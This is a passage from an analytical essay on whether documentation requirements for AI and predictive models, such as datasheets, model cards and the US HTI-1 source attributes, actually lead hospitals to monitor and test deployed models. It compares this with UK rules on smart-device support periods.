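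Direct studies are difficult partly because outsiders often can't tell who has complied with a documentation requirement. Since July 2023, New York City has required employers who use certain automated hiring tools to publish a recent bias audit of those tools. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had student investigators check 391 employers, and they found audit reports from 18 and notices to applicants from 13. Because the law lets employers judge whether their tools fall under it, an employer with no audit report might be breaking the law or might not use a tool that needs an audit. A researcher comparing hiring with and without audits could not have sorted most of these employers into the right group.

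### Experiments with readers

Most experiments have measured what people notice when they read a document rather than what they do afterwards. In 2020, Sendak and colleagues proposed an influential one-page "Model Facts" label for clinicians, but their paper does not test whether the label changes decisions.

Karen Boyd ran one of the few controlled comparisons, published in 2021 as *Datasheets for Datasets Help ML Engineers Notice and Understand Ethical Issues in Training Data*. A datasheet describes where a dataset came from, what it contains and what it is suitable for. Boyd gave 23 machine learning engineers a dataset with ethical problems deliberately included and asked them to think aloud while using it for a task. The eleven who also had a datasheet opened it, and they mentioned ethical issues earlier and more often than the engineers without one.

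This is decent evidence that a document can draw attention to a problem, though the groups were small. It is weaker evidence about maintenance, because the engineers had the datasheet in front of them while they worked on the data. Hospital staff who read "compare predicted with actual injuries every six months" have to remember the instruction half a year later and find someone to carry it out.

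Liang and colleagues, whose counts of model cards appeared in the previous section, also wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models on Hugging Face that had little or no documentation. They found a moderate association between adding the cards and higher weekly downloads, so a card may affect which model people choose. But it might do so just by explaining how to run the model, and downloads don't show whether anyone read about the model's limits or chose a more suitable model as a result.

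In medicine, the most informative trial tested explanations of individual predictions, not documents. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, 2023) asked 457 hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases. Without AI, their accuracy was 73.0%. When they saw predictions from a model with a built-in bias, such as a tendency to diagnose pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over, their accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points. Some clinicians also saw images highlighting what the model had relied on, which could have exposed the bias. Their accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, and the difference between the two groups could have been due to chance.

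The explanations may have helped a little, since the 95% confidence interval for their benefit was −2.7 to 7.2 points. A plain written warning that the model overdiagnoses pneumonia in old people might work better than a highlighted X-ray, but a clinician would probably read it months before meeting the patient, if at all. The trial gives reason to doubt that information alone protects patients from a failing model, but it did not test documents.

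None of these experiments involved the people who would be responsible for monitoring a model. A trial that did would not need to be very large. A provider could send half its hospitals the vague instructions for the kidney model ("install updates when released") and the other half the specific ones, which give a measure, a limit and a date for each check. If 30% of hospitals with the vague instructions checked the model within a year and 60% of those with the specific ones did, a trial with about 42 hospitals in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would not show whether patients did better, because it would measure only whether hospitals checked the model.

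### What hospitals say they do

Many US hospitals that used predictive models were already testing them before the American rule took effect. Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues (*Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals*, 2025) analysed 2,425 hospitals' answers to a 2023 survey. About 65% used predictive models, mostly from the company that supplied their records software. Of the hospitals with models, 61% had tested accuracy on their own data and 44% had tested for bias.

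Hospitals were more likely to have tested their models if they had high operating margins, belonged to a larger health system or developed their own models. A hospital that builds models already employs people who can test them. A small independent hospital that buys a model may have nobody who can test it, even though it has more to learn from the provider's documents. With better instructions, that hospital would know what to check, but it would still need to pay an analyst and collect the outcomes.

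According to a US government brief based on the following year's survey, 82% of hospitals using predictive AI in 2024 said they evaluated its accuracy, and 79% said they evaluated or monitored it after implementation. These figures may not be comparable with the 61%, because the two analyses may have counted evaluation differently. They are also self-reported, so a "yes" could mean that a hospital carefully compared predictions with outcomes, or only that someone confirmed at a meeting that the alerts were still running.

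If about 79% of hospitals already did some monitoring, a documentation rule could not have increased that share much. Its benefit would have had to come mainly from better checks at those hospitals or from new monitoring at the remaining fifth. A survey that records only whether hospitals monitor would not detect improvements in how they do it.

NIST AI 800-4, a March 2026 report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, covers AI more broadly. It draws on three workshops and 87 papers to describe why deployed systems are hard to monitor. The problems include a lack of trusted methods, poor information sharing, cost and unclear responsibility.

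Lifecycle documents could directly help people share information. They could also settle some questions of responsibility, such as whether the company or the hospital collects outcome labels. They can't supply a trusted method where none exists, and following them may add to a hospital's costs. Workshops and papers are good for identifying the obstacles to monitoring, but they can't show which one prevents the most monitoring, and even a perfect document will change little if the main obstacle is cost.

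### The dispute over the American source attributes

HTI-1 required suppliers of certified records software to show users 31 items of information, called source attributes, about each predictive tool. Users got access to the attributes at the start of 2025, and the government proposed removing them at the end of that year. The government and its critics then had to say what evidence they had.

The proposal, ASTP/ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2025), came from the same office that wrote the requirement. It gives four reasons: software developers had reported that most clinicians lack the time or technical background to use the attributes; the expected benefits had not appeared; developers of certified software faced requirements that other health technology companies did not; and the burden of the requirements held back innovation.

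The office had no public evidence that any doctor, nurse or administrator had opened an attribute, or that the requirement had led any hospital to drop a poor algorithm or test one on local data. It concluded that it had been wrong to assume hospitals would find the information valuable when choosing and using tools.

The office had once predicted that better-informed hospitals would choose more sensitive models, saving up to $3 billion over ten years from sepsis alone. However, more than 100 organisations were still using Epic's original sepsis model in August 2025, three years after its replacement came out. That fits the government's view, but it can't show that the attributes had no effect, because we don't know how quickly hospitals would have switched without them.

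The cost of the attributes is hard to assess. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports estimated savings of $108.1 million a year, but the attributes account for only part of that figure. It covers the whole final rule, which also removes 14 other certification criteria and cuts back on testing. If the attributes had delivered two-fifths of the maximum predicted sepsis savings, or about $120 million a year, that benefit would have exceeded the savings from the entire rule. The government's case therefore depends much more on the claim that the attributes had no benefits than on the size of their costs.

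Hospitals may not see much of the savings either. Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) points out that the government assumes in its own analysis that developers will spend the money on innovation instead of lowering their prices. ONC says in its final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), that developers will have more time for hospitals' specific technical needs and that more competition will give hospitals more choice. That could help a hospital that wants its supplier to fix a model, but nothing obliges the supplier to use the time that way.

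#### The objections

The American Hospital Association (2026), which has nearly 5,000 member organisations, asked the government to keep the requirement. Hospitals had told it that this was one of the few transparency standards that helped them decide which AI tools to buy and how to introduce them. This partly answers the claim that nobody used the attributes, but the association's letter names no hospital that rejected a tool, tested one or changed its monitoring because of them. Members also received the information at no direct cost, so they had little reason to want it removed even if it was only slightly useful.

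California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also objected. In 2022, his department began an inquiry into how hospitals deal with racial and ethnic bias in commercial decision tools (California Department of Justice, 2026). Many of the hospitals it questioned relied on vendors' assurances that their tools were ethical and unbiased, and they generally knew little about how vendors had built them. Bonta argues that if some clinicians find the attributes hard to use, the government should improve them instead of abolishing them.

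The inquiry is good evidence that hospitals lacked information, but it started more than two years before they had access to the attributes. It therefore gives a reason for the requirement but can't show whether it worked. Bonta also cites a survey by the Coalition for Health AI, an industry and hospital group, in which about 90% of more than 150 respondents rated transparency as important. People who join an organisation devoted to trustworthy health AI are likely to say that. The coalition had also put its own model cards to use in 36 health systems, which is better evidence of demand because those systems gave time to the project, not just an opinion.

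Most of Bonta's letter is about discrimination rather than loss of performance over time. Federal law requires health providers to make reasonable efforts to identify decision tools that use factors such as race, sex or age, and he argues that this is harder without the tools' documented attributes. A document could help providers identify these tools even if it never prompted a hospital to check for drift.

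The government and its critics also had different readers in mind. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) reports that a large majority of commenters on the attributes opposed removing them, and that some said the real readers were the hospital teams responsible for buying, safety and oversight. A nurse on a night shift has no reason to look up how often the supplier retrains a sepsis model, but the staff member who signs the contract does. Evidence that clinicians ignored the attributes is therefore weak evidence that hospitals ignored them.

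#### How much the missing evidence shows

The government took its claim about clinicians from a letter that the EHR Association, which represents records software developers, sent on April 16, 2025, fifteen weeks after users got access to the attributes. The association's members had an interest in the outcome because they had to supply the attributes. They were also well placed to know how people used their software, but the proposal cites no usage figures. The association later welcomed the final rule for adopting a number of its recommendations (EHR Association, 2026).

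Even if the attributes were working well, little evidence would have been public by the end of 2025. A hospital that decides not to buy a model after reading about its poor test results has no reason to publish a paper about the decision. Researchers would have had less than a year to collect data on hospitals' decisions, analyse them and publish the results. Suppose a supportive study had a 10% chance of appearing by then if the requirement worked, and a 1% chance if it didn't. Seeing no such study should then have lowered a 50% estimate that the requirement works only to about 48%.

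These probabilities are invented, but no reasonable ones would justify concluding from "we have seen no evidence" that "the assumption was incorrect". The critics have a similar problem, because hospitals can say they value information without acting on it. One can still defend the repeal by arguing that a costly requirement should be kept only if it is shown to be worthwhile, but that is a view about the burden of proof, not a finding about the attributes.

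The government could have used the national hospital survey described above to check whether the attributes led more hospitals to test models locally. The survey included roughly 1,600 hospitals with predictive models in 2023, and about 1,450 in each of two years would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 61% to 66% in the share that test accuracy locally. Local testing might have been increasing anyway, so the government would also have needed to ask about each kind of model separately. If testing had increased much more for tools from records software developers, which had to come with attributes, than for tools that hospitals built themselves, that would have been reasonable evidence that the attributes helped.

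The repeal gives researchers a second chance at such a study, because they can now check whether testing declines. They would have to account for hospitals that keep the attributes by writing them into contracts, since those hospitals probably monitor most carefully anyway.

#### After the repeal

Commenters warned that the work of vetting AI would move from developers to hospitals. According to Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026), ONC has said it may return to AI oversight in a future rule, though it's unclear whether that rule would restore any transparency requirement. Until then, hospitals that want the information will mostly have to negotiate for it.

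A large buyer can effectively oversee companies that use AI. Nonalgorithmic describes a pilot in six states in which Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, pays six companies to review treatment requests with the help of AI. In the first three months, Medicare's managers demanded corrections from four of the companies over problems such as late decisions and apparently wrong denials. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and total approvals rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed the rest.

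The AI may have been supposed to send doubtful cases to a clinician, so the Texas figures don't prove that it performed badly. It matters more here that Medicare acted because it had checked the companies' performance. The regional hospital can't count on the same response from the supplier of its kidney model, because it is a far less important customer to that supplier than Medicare is to those companies. Buyers with little bargaining power would benefit most from a standard set of disclosures, but they are also the least likely to have staff who can use it.

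### Support periods for smart devices

The closest existing test of a stated lifetime comes from consumer electronics. Since April 29, 2024, British law has required makers of internet-connected products such as doorbells, televisions and phones to publish the minimum period for which they will provide security updates, with an end date. The law does not set a minimum length, so a company can comply by promising updates for only a short time, much as a provider could comply with the EU AI Act by stating a short expected lifetime.

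Without such a rule, most companies don't give the information. For *Smart Device Makers' Failure to Provide Updates May Leave You Smarting* (2024), US Federal Trade Commission staff checked the product web pages of 184 smart devices and found that only 21 (11%) stated how long the device would receive software updates. An enforced legal requirement would almost certainly improve on that, but the study doesn't test the British rule, because it counted disclosures in a country without a general requirement. It also didn't measure whether companies delivered the updates they had promised.

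Some evidence suggests that buyers would use the information. In a 2020 experiment by Shane Johnson and colleagues, about 3,000 people chose between hypothetical smart products, and security labels affected which ones they picked and how much they were willing to pay. If real buyers behave like this, companies have a reason to promise longer support. But people may give labels less attention in a shop, where they are spending their own money and have many other things to compare.

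Phone makers started promising longer support before the British rule took effect, so it is difficult to credit the rule for the change. Google announced seven years of updates for its Pixel 8 in October 2023, and Samsung did the same for its Galaxy S24 in January 2024. The companies knew the rule was coming, so it may have influenced them, but competition with each other and planned rules in other countries may have too. No published study seems to have compared support periods before and after the rule, or between products it covers and similar ones it doesn't.

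Even firm evidence that the rule lengthened support would apply only partly to AI, because a support period and an expected lifetime are different kinds of statement.

| | Support period of a smart doorbell | Expected lifetime of the kidney model |
|---|---|---|
| What the company states | How long it will provide updates | How long the model will work as intended |
| What decides whether the statement holds | The company's own conduct | Also the hospital's patients, treatments and data |
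| How a customer finds out that it hasn't held | Updates stop arriving | Someone compares predictions with outcomes |
| Whether one update suits every customer | Usually | Often not |

A support period is a promise about something the company controls, and outsiders can check whether the company keeps it. Security researchers can test a doorbell in their own laboratory and publish what they find, which puts pressure on the manufacturer. An expected lifetime is partly a forecast about what will happen in hospitals the company doesn't control, and any evidence that the forecast was wrong is in patient records that outsiders can't see.

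The EU's Cyber Resilience Act goes further than the British rule by requiring manufacturers to deal with security flaws throughout the support period, which must usually last at least five years. Manufacturers can do this without their customers' help. The same duty would be much harder for the kidney model's provider, which would need the regional hospital's data and outcomes to retrain the model for that hospital.

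An AI provider could still make a similar promise about what it does control. It could commit to testing the kidney model every year until December 2029, sending each hospital the results, and supplying a corrected version within a set time if the model fails. It could separately forecast how long the model will stay accurate, stating the measure and limit the forecast refers to. A hospital could then hold the provider to its promise even if the forecast proved wrong.
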